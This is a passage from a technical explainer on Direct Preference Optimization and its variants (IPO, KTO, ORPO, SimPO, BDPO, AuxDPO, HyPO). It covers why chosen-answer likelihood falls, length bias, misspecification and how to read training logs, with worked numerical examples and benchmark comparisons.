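A small drop in the likelihood of chosen answers on held-out pairs is no cause for alarm. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. If the reference model reproduces the distribution of chosen answers exactly, their average log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so any move away from the reference model can only lower it. Developers aim for roughly this condition when they fine-tune on the chosen answers first. But it never holds exactly, and Razin and colleagues found datasets on which the chosen answers became more likely, so the drop is not inevitable.

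Whether a dip is large depends on the length of the answer. A log-ratio of −5 is a large change for an answer of seven tokens, but for an answer of 300 tokens it means each token is only about 1.7 per cent less likely on average.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if these answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

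They demonstrated both kinds with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, where each answer is a single token. They trained on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" gained probability. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

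A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and scores each possible next token by multiplying this vector with the token's own vector. Suppose each vector has just one number, and the tokens' numbers are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", a training step moves the hidden number in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, which is also the direction of "Yes".

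| Token | Its number | Probability before | Probability after the hidden number rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 10% | 49% |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 60% | 39% |
| Never (rejected) | −1.5 | 30% | 12% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now more likely than either. In a real model, the vectors have thousands of numbers and the token vectors also change during training, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same relation determines which other tokens gain most. When two answers are similar, subtracting their vectors cancels what they share, and the remainder may point in an unintended direction.

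For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors at each token of the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A high score predicts that the chosen answer will lose probability. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training. The team tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

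The consequences for safety training can be serious. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe prompt in a set, marked refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. The data was on-policy and the labelling rule was sensible, but the model already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for over 70 per cent of the prompts. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and the drops on test prompts were similar.

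Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but the problem returned when more pairs were kept. Few developers have enough data to discard 85 per cent of their pairs. A less drastic precaution is to count the pairs that contain two answers of the same kind, such as two refusals, and remove those first. Outside safety training, Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be mostly benign, because DPO has often improved general instruction following.

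### Decline late in training

Besides training on similar answers, running DPO for too long on off-policy data can make even the desired answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains this by a "squeezing effect".

The effect comes from how a model converts scores into probabilities. Lowering a token's log-probability by gradient descent reduces its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of the others rises most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, and training pushes down the last. After a step of size 1 on the scores, the probabilities are about 68, 25, 6 and 0.2 per cent. The rejected token had at most 1 percentage point to lose, so the most likely token gained mainly at the expense of the other two. If the rejected token had started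 at 50 per cent, all three others would have gained.

Where the two answers share the same text, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this side effect. After they diverge, the rejected answer's tokens follow text that isn't in the chosen answer, so only the downward push acts there. Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, this change can also affect the chosen answer.

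If this is right, the damage should come late in training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the model's confidence in the chosen answer eventually falls as DPO continues, and that the squeezing intensifies as the rejected answer becomes very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, finds the squeezing with "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on these pairs is small, but the gradient from the rejected answer can still be disproportionately large. This may be another reason why Xiao and colleagues got worse models when they used the worst of 200 samples as the rejected answer.

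Dang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynPO*, observed such a run from start to finish when they trained models to describe videos. The implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers fell, especially at higher learning rates, and the gradient from rejected answers grew larger than the gradient from chosen ones. The model first became better than the fine-tuned model it started from, then worse. They argue that DPO's small learning rate, about a twentieth of the usual rate for fine-tuning, hides the problem by keeping the model close to its starting point.

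The simplest remedy is therefore to stop training earlier or take smaller steps, though the model then learns less from the data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimiser. It attributes the squeezing to directions in which the loss has high curvature, and uses a method that penalises this curvature.

### Changing the loss to protect the chosen answer

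Several modified losses penalise a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The oldest fix adds an NLL term on the chosen answer:

loss = DPO loss + α × (−log π(y_w | x))

This pushes the chosen answer up directly, but the weight α is hard to set. Cho and colleagues point out that the DPO part of the gradient on the chosen answer's log-probability is at most β and shrinks as the margin grows, whereas the NLL part stays at α. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the NLL part is twenty times as large at the start of training, and the ratio grows later. The run then becomes mostly fine-tuning on the chosen answers, with a little preference training. In the 100-epoch experiment, the chosen answers' probabilities rose towards 1 and the policy moved far from the reference model. Plots of the loss for a toy case suggested that weights of 0.01 and 0.1 do not fix DPO's problem, while 10 distorts the training badly.

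These values assume that the NLL is summed over the answer's tokens. Software that takes the average divides the term by the answer's length, so a weight copied from someone else's code may have a quite different effect.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the loss alone as long as the chosen answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that point it subtracts a penalty from the margin:

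−log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − λ × max(0, −r̂(x, y_w)) )

Cho and colleagues argue that the DPO-Positive loss still approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, so it keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling but does little to raise it. Their toy example supports this. In the experiment with the Qwen model, however, DPO-Positive did raise the probability of the chosen answers and kept the policy close to the reference model.

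Their own method, Bounded DPO (BDPO), limits what the loss can gain from the rejected answer. In place of the policy's probability for that answer it uses a mixture,

λ π(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l | x)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability, so a rejected answer can add at most 0.07 to the margin when β is 0.1. Any further margin has to come from the chosen answer. Cho and colleagues prove for a single pair that the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability if the loss falls at every step. In a large dataset, the loss can rise for some pairs while the average falls, so individual chosen answers don't have this guarantee.

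Here are the losses for the Canberra pair with β = 0.1. The column headings give the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers.

| Loss | 0 and 0 (start) | +2 and −3 | −5 and −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| DPO with NLL term, α = 1 | 4.29 | 2.07 | 8.91 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 1.70 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

DPO's loss is the only one that is lower for the displaced policy in the last column than at the start. DPO-Positive avoids this only if λ is large enough. With λ = 1, its loss in the last column would be 0.47, still lower than at the start.

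BDPO scored slightly higher than the other methods on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with checkable instructions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.7 after DPO, 72.5 after DPO-Positive, 73.5 with the NLL term and 74.3 after BDPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.3, 26.5, 26.0 and 27.2, in the same order. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and 1.5 points correspond to about eight prompts, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

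In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that an NLL term also prevented the drop, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate further. Filtering addresses the cause, because a model can't learn a clear preference from two nearly equivalent answers, whatever the loss. It seems sensible to clean the data first and change the loss only if the chosen log-ratios still fall steadily.

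### Length growth

Models often write longer answers after DPO, partly because the preference data tends to favor longer answers. The loss can amplify this bias because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens.

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 150, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The log-ratios rise by 3 and 1.5, so at β = 0.1 the margin grows by 0.15, although the policy has learned nothing about what makes one answer better. If the rejected answer is longer, lowering every token's log-probability also increases the margin, which may contribute to displacement. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected answer was often longer in pairs with high CHES scores.

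A long chosen answer also trains the model to keep writing, because at each point where a shorter answer could have ended, the loss rewards it for producing another word instead of the end-of-sequence token.

Park and colleagues proposed a length penalty in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a method usually called R-DPO. It subtracts α for every token from the reward in the original objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of r(x, y), where |y| is the number of tokens, gives the loss

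−log σ( margin + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

The added term does not depend on the policy, so it changes only each pair's weight in the gradient. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.027 instead of 0.050 if its chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.073 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Training therefore gives less weight to pairs where the chosen answer may have won because it was longer, and more to pairs where it won despite being shorter.

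A length penalty adds another setting to tune, and it penalizes useful detail as well as padding. In a dataset of worked mathematical solutions, for instance, the longer answer may be preferred because it includes steps the shorter one omits.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the likelihood computation to separate the preference for verbosity from other preferences. It reports that answers became 10 to 40 per cent shorter and performance improved, especially in reasoning. If this result holds up, much of the length that ordinary DPO adds is padding.

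Length growth does not appear in the usual training logs. To detect it, the developer has to generate answers to a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint and record their average length. This measurement also matters when comparing DPO with rationale-DPO. Splitting held-out pairs by whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter than the rejected one also helps. If the policy ranks pairs much more accurately when the chosen answer is longer, it is probably using length as a cue.

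### When the policy cannot express the true reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) examines what happens when this assumption fails. Each setting of the network's parameters yields one implicit reward function. A network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-answer combinations, so the true reward is usually not among the functions it can express. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

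In that case DPO picks the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, as measured by the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities for each kind of pair, weighted by how often that pair occurs. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, even with sound labels and unlimited data.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. The table shows the results of minimising the DPO loss with β = 1 on two datasets. The first has 50 comparisons of A with C, 5 of A with B and 5 of B with C. The second has the same number of comparisons for each pair.

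| | True reward | Before training | DPO, mostly A against C | DPO, equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | | 0 | 0.40 | −0.43 |
| Probability of A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Probability of B | 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Probability of C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.17 |

In the first dataset, most comparisons show that A is better than C. The policy can fit them only by raising θ, which makes B, the best answer, the least likely of the three. The average reward drops below its starting value. RLHF with a correct reward model would not cause this drop, because it maximises the average reward directly and could always stay at the starting point.

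Equal counts fix this example but don't work in every case. If the reference model starts at θ = 2, where it strongly favours A, DPO on equal counts lowers the average reward by about 0.03. Choosing reliable counts would require knowing the true reward.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The theory is accurate for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model, but typical values are 0.1 or below. A model with billions of parameters is also much more flexible than one with a single adjustable parameter. Still, the mechanism suggests grouping the held-out pairs by task or by type of difference and watching the margin in each group. If a rare group's margin turns negative while the overall margin grows, updates from the common groups may be outweighing its own, although mislabelled pairs would produce the same pattern.

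### AuxDPO

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the training set. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( margin + δ_w − δ_l )

Without restrictions, the δ values could fit every preference and leave the policy unchanged, so Gopalan and colleagues restrict them. Near the reference model, a reward affects RLHF only through the average of reward × ∇log π_ref(y | x) over the reference model's answers. Reward changes that leave this average the same therefore don't change the best policy. AuxDPO either requires the average of δ × ∇log π_ref(y | x) to be zero or adds a penalty that keeps it near zero.

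In the example, the gradients for A, B and C at θ = 0 are +1, −1 and 0, so the restriction requires δ to be the same for A and B. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express with θ = −0.5, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ can absorb. To a first approximation, RLHF would also reach θ = −0.5, where the average reward is 1.20. The result no longer depends on the number of comparisons of each kind.

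The δ values are numbers fitted during training, and the finished model does not use them. They are unrelated to rationales because they contain no information about why an answer won.

In the main experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They also trained it on pairs made from 80 per cent of MMLU-Pro and tested it on the rest. Before this training, the model scored 25.4 per cent.

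| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

A 14-point gain on a knowledge test is surprising for a model trained on general preferences, which teach few facts about chemistry or law. Some of the gain may come from answering in the expected format. The comparison with DPO is still informative because both methods used the same data, but other teams need to repeat it. AuxDPO also needs gradients from the reference model, which raised memory use on most of the GPUs in the team's setup from about 29 to 82 GiB.

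### Weak generalisation of the implicit reward

Some developers use the implicit reward of a trained policy to label new pairs for another round of DPO. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared how accurately implicit and separately trained reward models distinguish preferred from rejected answers. They concluded that the implicit reward generalises poorly and that developers who run several rounds of DPO should include a separate reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also describes weaker generalisation as a trade-off for DPO's simplicity.

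One plausible reason is that the implicit reward depends on exact tokens. Training may raise the probability of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" more than that of "It's Canberra". A separate reward model instead computes its score from a hidden vector that summarises the whole answer, and two paraphrases can have similar vectors even when they share few words.

Learning to rank one dataset's pairs may not carry over to another's. In 2025, Gopalan and colleagues measured how often a policy scores the chosen answer above the rejected one on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. After DPO on part of that benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the rest was 56 per cent higher than the untrained model's. After DPO on UltraFeedback, it was only 14 per cent higher, and Qwen3-0.6B's was 8 per cent lower. AuxDPO on UltraFeedback raised accuracy by 32 per cent for Llama and 18 per cent for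 Qwen. The scores use the policy's own probabilities without subtracting the reference model's, so this isn't a pure test of the implicit reward.

To detect the problem, a developer needs held-out pairs from at least two sources, one of which supplied no training data. Training a separate reward model for labelling makes the process more complicated than DPO alone, but that model only has to score answers, so DPO itself stays the same.

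### Reading the logs

The table is for developers who log the margin and both log-ratios on held-out pairs and sample answers at each checkpoint. Most signals have more than one possible cause, so the last column gives a first step.

| Signal | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The first loss is far from 0.693 in plain DPO | Wrong reference model, or a bug in the log-probabilities | Compare policy and reference on one pair before training |
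| The margin grows and the chosen log-ratio dips slightly, then levels off | Normal DPO behaviour | Read samples to confirm |
| The chosen log-ratio falls steadily from the start | Chosen and rejected answers too similar | Rank pairs by CHES and remove those with two answers of the same kind |
| The chosen log-ratio rises at first, then falls as the rejected one becomes very low | Squeezing, from long training or easy rejected answers | Use an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate |
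| The chosen log-ratio climbs on training pairs but not on held-out ones | Overfitting, often from a large NLL weight | Lower the weight or stop earlier |
| The margin keeps growing while benchmark scores decline | Over-optimisation (IPO limits the margin for this reason) | Use an earlier checkpoint or a higher β |
| Sampled answers get longer at each checkpoint | Length bias in the data or the loss | Compare accuracy on pairs with longer and shorter chosen answers, then try a length penalty |
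| The overall margin grows but turns negative for one kind of pair | Too few pairs of that kind, or wrong labels | Inspect the labels, then add pairs |
| Ranking accuracy is high on the training source and near 50 per cent on another | Weak generalisation | Add pairs from other sources and label new ones with a separate reward model |

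## Choosing between DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are the best-known alternatives to DPO. IPO limits the margin between preferred and rejected responses, which DPO leaves unlimited. KTO removes the need for preference pairs, ORPO removes the separate supervised fine-tuning stage, and SimPO removes the reference model.

Two quantities are enough to write all five losses. Let s be an answer's log-ratio, as before, and let a be its average log-probability per token under the policy, which is log π(y | x) divided by the number of tokens. The subscripts w and l again mark the chosen and the rejected answer. The DPO loss is then

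−log σ( β(s_w − s_l) )

### IPO: a margin with a limit

If labelers choose one answer over another in a share p of comparisons, the DPO loss is smallest when the margin equals log(p / (1 − p)). This is 1.5 for p = 0.82, 4.6 for p = 0.99, and infinite for p = 1. Most datasets contain a single label per pair, so p is effectively 1 and DPO has no finite optimum. Raising β doesn't help, because an infinite margin requires an infinite difference in log-ratios at any β. The policy therefore keeps moving until training ends.

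Azar and colleagues (2024) proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to fix this. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

( s_w − s_l − 1/(2β) )²

In IPO, the difference in log-ratios should reach 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01. Overshooting the target adds as much loss as falling short by the same amount. If labelers disagree, the best difference shrinks to (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the probability that they prefer the chosen response. At β = 0.1, if labelers prefer it 80 per cent of the time, the target is 3 instead of 5.

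IPO needs the same data and memory as DPO. Its main weakness is that a pair's gradient grows without limit as the pair moves away from the target. At β = 0.1, a mislabelled pair whose log-ratios differ by −45 gets ten times the gradient weight of a fresh pair, whereas in DPO it would get at most twice the weight. Some of IPO's training also goes to pulling back pairs that the policy already separates well.

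Settings do not transfer easily between implementations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) writes the loss as (z − 1)², where the margin z already includes β. This doubles the target for a given β. Some software also averages the log-ratio over tokens. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), length normalisation is common in DPO-like methods even when it isn't stated.

### KTO: single answers marked good or bad

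Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, and no second answer exists to compare it with. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) designed KTO for such data. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss for one answer is

- if it is marked good: λ_good × (1 − σ(β(s − z)))
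- if it is marked bad: λ_bad × (1 − σ(β(z − s)))

The reference point z estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. The software computes it from each batch by scoring prompts paired with answers to other prompts. A good answer should gain more probability than z, and a bad one less. The two weights compensate for unbalanced data. If a log contains nine good answers for every bad one, the developer can weight the bad ones nine times as heavily.

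KTO can also use preference pairs. As *GPO* (2025) explains, each answer in the pair then contributes its own term to the loss. This discards the information that the two answers were compared with each other.

A less obvious weakness of KTO is that it largely ignores hard examples. Its gradient weight is largest when s is close to z and shrinks as s moves away in either direction. At β = 0.1, a good answer with β(s − z) = −5, which the policy has made much less likely than it should be, gets a weight of 0.0007, compared with 0.025 at the start of training. DPO would give a pair with a margin of −5 a weight of 0.099, almost its maximum. KTO largely ignores wrong labels for the same reason, which is useful with noisy feedback.

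### ORPO: fine-tuning and preferences in one stage

Supervised fine-tuning on good answers often makes similar bad ones more probable too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss itself. In their Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), the loss is

−a_w − λ log σ( log odds_w − log odds_l )

The first term is the usual NLL, averaged over tokens. The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), where p = exp(a) is its typical probability per token. If p were instead the probability of the whole answer, it would be so small (e.g. 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷) that the odds would barely differ from p.

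ORPO needs preference pairs but no reference model, and it can start from a pretrained model. However, it appears to produce worse models. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback in several ways and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
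| Fine-tuning only | 6.7 |
| ORPO in one stage, from the pretrained model | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then full ORPO | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 23.4 |

The second stage helped only after the team removed the fine-tuning term, which they say is partly redundant because ORPO's preference term already contains −log p for the chosen answer. They also multiplied the log-odds by a factor β, which the original ORPO lacks, and tuning β added another 3.5 points in a related experiment. The best version of ORPO is thus a two-stage method with a β, much like DPO but without the reference model.

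### SimPO: average probability and a target margin

DPO rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was. When the model later generates text, only its present probability matters. The two can disagree: Meng, Xia and Chen found that after DPO, the order of two answers by implicit reward matched their order by probability only about half the time. Their Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO, 2024) works on the policy's probabilities directly:

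−log σ( β(a_w − a_l) − m )

SimPO needs to average log-probabilities over tokens because it has no reference model's log-probability to subtract, and without averaging, long answers would tend to score worse. The target margin m pushes the chosen answer's score further above the rejected one's. With β = 2 and m = 1, the loss falls below log 2 once a_w exceeds a_l by 0.5, when the chosen answer's tokens are typically 1.65 times as probable as the rejected one's.

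SimPO trains on preference pairs and needs only one model in memory, but nothing in its loss keeps the policy near its starting point. *Explicit Preference Optimization*, which proposes a rival method, warns that training SimPO to convergence always causes overfitting.

β and m also interact. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SimPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small model. On pairs whose answers scored close together, with β = 2, lowering m from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2 to 49.5 per cent. On pairs with large score gaps, with β = 10, the same change hardly mattered (31.5 and 30.2 per cent). Fan and colleagues attribute this to the data, but β also differed between the tests. The required gap per token is m/β, so it fell from 3 to 0.5 in the first test and only from 0.6 to 0.1 in the second. Since a_w cannot exceed zero, meeting a gap of 3 requires the rejected answer's tokens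 to have a typical probability of 5 per cent or less, which would damage most models. Developers tuning SimPO should therefore think in terms of m/β.

### The losses on one pair

The Canberra pair shows how much the losses differ. As before, we assume that the short answer has 7 tokens and a starting log-probability of −3.6, and that the long one has 40 tokens and a starting log-probability of −20.4, so both start at about −0.51 per token. Each row below is a possible state of the policy, described by the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

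| Log-ratios | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | ORPO, λ = 1 | SimPO, β = 2, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (start) | 0.69 | 25 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| +2 and −3 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| −5 and −10 | 0.47 | 0 | 2.37 | 2.07 |
| −5 and −15 | 0.31 | 25 | 2.22 | 1.86 |

DPO's loss is lowest in the last row, the example of displacement from the previous section. IPO's loss is as high there as before training, because the difference of 10 overshoots the target of 5. But IPO can still make the chosen answer less likely. In the third row, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen just as much as in the last row, and the IPO loss is zero.

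ORPO and SimPO both rank the second row best and the two displaced policies below the untrained one. The short answer's tokens now have a typical probability of 29 per cent, while the long answer's have 47 per cent (third row) or 41 per cent (fourth row). The agreement between the two columns is expected because *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025), a formal comparison of objectives, puts SimPO and ORPO in the same class. It puts DPO and IPO each in a class of its own and finds that KTO does not reduce to a comparison of pairs.

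SimPO does not prevent displacement. Its loss falls whenever the gap between the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers widens, even if both averages drop. Fan and colleagues saw the rewards of chosen and rejected answers decline together in AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO.

### Changes proposed in 2026

HyPO, short for Hybrid-DPO, keeps the reference model but ignores it on some pairs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, start from pairs where the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Let D be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and D_ref the same difference under the reference model. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(D − D_ref)). If D_ref = −3 and training has raised D to −1, the policy still finds the rejected answer more probable,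 but the loss registers an improvement of 2. With β = 1, the gradient weight has already dropped to 0.12. HyPO replaces D_ref with zero whenever it is negative:

−log σ( β(D − max(0, D_ref)) )

The weight in the example is then 0.73, so training continues to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. On all other pairs, HyPO is identical to DPO, and it takes the same time to run.

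With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.5 per cent, against 40.9 for DPO. That version also used a reference model already trained with SimPO and a constant margin similar to m. Without these two additions, the average gain over DPO on the two Llama models fell from 8.9 to 4.7 points, so the change to the loss accounts for about half of the improvement.

Yuan and colleagues call these pairs "pessimistic", a name that tends to hide how heavily D_ref depends on length. If the labels of the Canberra pair were swapped, D_ref would be −16.8. HyPO may therefore push hardest on pairs whose chosen answer is long. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.8 points over DPO and the raw win rate by 16.5, as one would expect if the answers had become longer. Yuan and colleagues also warn that if a label is wrong and the reference model is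 right to disagree with it, HyPO amplifies the error.

Fan and colleagues tried to remove SimPO's tuning problem. Their method, ξ-DPO, divides the gap per token by its largest possible size:

g = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

This ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out of it. The loss is the squared shortfall of g from a target ξ, and pairs that have passed the target receive almost no gradient. For the Canberra pair, g is about 0 before training and 0.44 when the log-ratios are +2 and −3. With ξ = 0.35, the pair would then have passed the target and would receive almost no gradient.

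The developer sets ξ by computing g for every training pair before training and taking a high percentile. The developer still has to choose which percentile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th for data labelled by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for data from a weaker one. On four model setups, the method beat carefully tuned SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points in length-controlled win rate. Switching off the gradient past the target was essential. When the squared loss instead pulled well-separated pairs back towards the target, as IPO's does, the win rate fell from 57.5 to 21.7 per cent, below the untrained model's 24.0.

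Ordinary DPO sums the log-ratios of all tokens and applies the logistic loss once, while autoregressive DPO applies it at each step and sums the results. Suppose an answer pair has two parts with margins of +3 and −1. In ordinary DPO, the total margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13, which leaves little to learn. Computed part by part, the loss is 0.05 + 1.31 = 1.36, nearly all of it from the part with the negative margin. However, two free-form answers rarely correspond step by step, so comparing them at the same position may not mean much.

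### Whether the variants differ once someone tunes them

Papers that introduce an algorithm usually report that it outperforms the baselines, but scores for the same baseline vary widely between papers. DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct has a length-controlled win rate of 20.3 per cent in the comparison by Fan and colleagues and 35.1 per cent in the one by Yuan and colleagues. This 15-point gap is due to data and settings, and it is larger than most of the gains either paper reports.

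Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful comparison. They tested eight algorithms with the same fine-tuned starting models and data, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. In a simple summarisation task, models trained with seven of the eight algorithms beat the reference summaries in over 90 per cent of comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions, the differences between algorithms were mostly within the error margins. A pattern appeared only with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On these models, DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, which compare the two answers in a pair, all did better than four losses that score each answer separately.

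KTO was not among the eight losses, but APO-Zero, one of the four that score answers separately, is the same as KTO on paired data with z fixed at zero and equal weights. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts, the Llama model scored 17.3 per cent with APO-Zero and 19.0 per cent with DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that separate scoring wastes capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't change their order.

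Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, used each algorithm's published settings instead of tuning them. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 209,000 pairs and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning, code and knowledge over three runs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table also includes results from Gorbatovski and colleagues and from one of Fan and colleagues' setups. All figures are percentages.

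| | Gorbatovski: Llama 8B, Arena-Hard, tuned | Dutulescu: Olmo 3 7B, 11 benchmarks | Fan: Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Li: Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Li: Qwen 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 19.1 | 40.7 | 35.9 | 52.4 | 81.4 |
| KTO | – | 40.3 | 38.3 | 50.5 | 80.2 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | – | 31.6 | 53.9 | – |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 38.2 | 85.8 |

No algorithm scores best on every benchmark, and SimPO ranks first on some and last on others. Arena-Hard scores have error margins of about two points in each direction, so even SimPO's lead over DPO there could be due to chance.

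Li's study is the largest, with 20 variants of DPO and five runs of each at 1.5 billion parameters. None beat plain DPO significantly, but with so few runs and a strict correction for multiple tests, the study could have missed real differences as large as ORPO's four-point lead.

SimPO did significantly worse than DPO in that experiment, but Li ran it with β = 0.1 and m = 0.5, whereas Yuan and colleagues search β values between 2 and 10 for losses that average over tokens. At β = 0.1, the gap in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses would have to reach 5 to meet the margin, and nearly every pair keeps the same gradient weight throughout training. The loss then resembles the unweighted baseline that produced gibberish in the first DPO experiments.

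With the same settings, SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters, and Li concludes that rankings reverse with model size. But much of the reversal reflects formatting, because the strict scoring rule accepts an answer only in the expected format. Under a looser rule that extracts the number from free text, SimPO drops to about 81 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning rises from 76 to about 80. The 7-billion-parameter results also amount to one run per algorithm, because a software bug made repeated runs identical.

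DPO's settings can matter more than switching to another loss. Dutulescu and colleagues varied β and found that DPO did best at about 0.02, rather than the usual 0.1, and collapsed at 0.002. Their own method reduces the penalty on tokens of the rejected answer whose gradients resemble those of chosen answers. In the Canberra pair, DPO penalises the clause that correctly names the capital along with the false claim about Sydney. The new method stayed stable over the whole range of β and reached 47.8 per cent at the lowest value. Computing its token weights took 63 GPU-hours, in addition to 40 for each training run.

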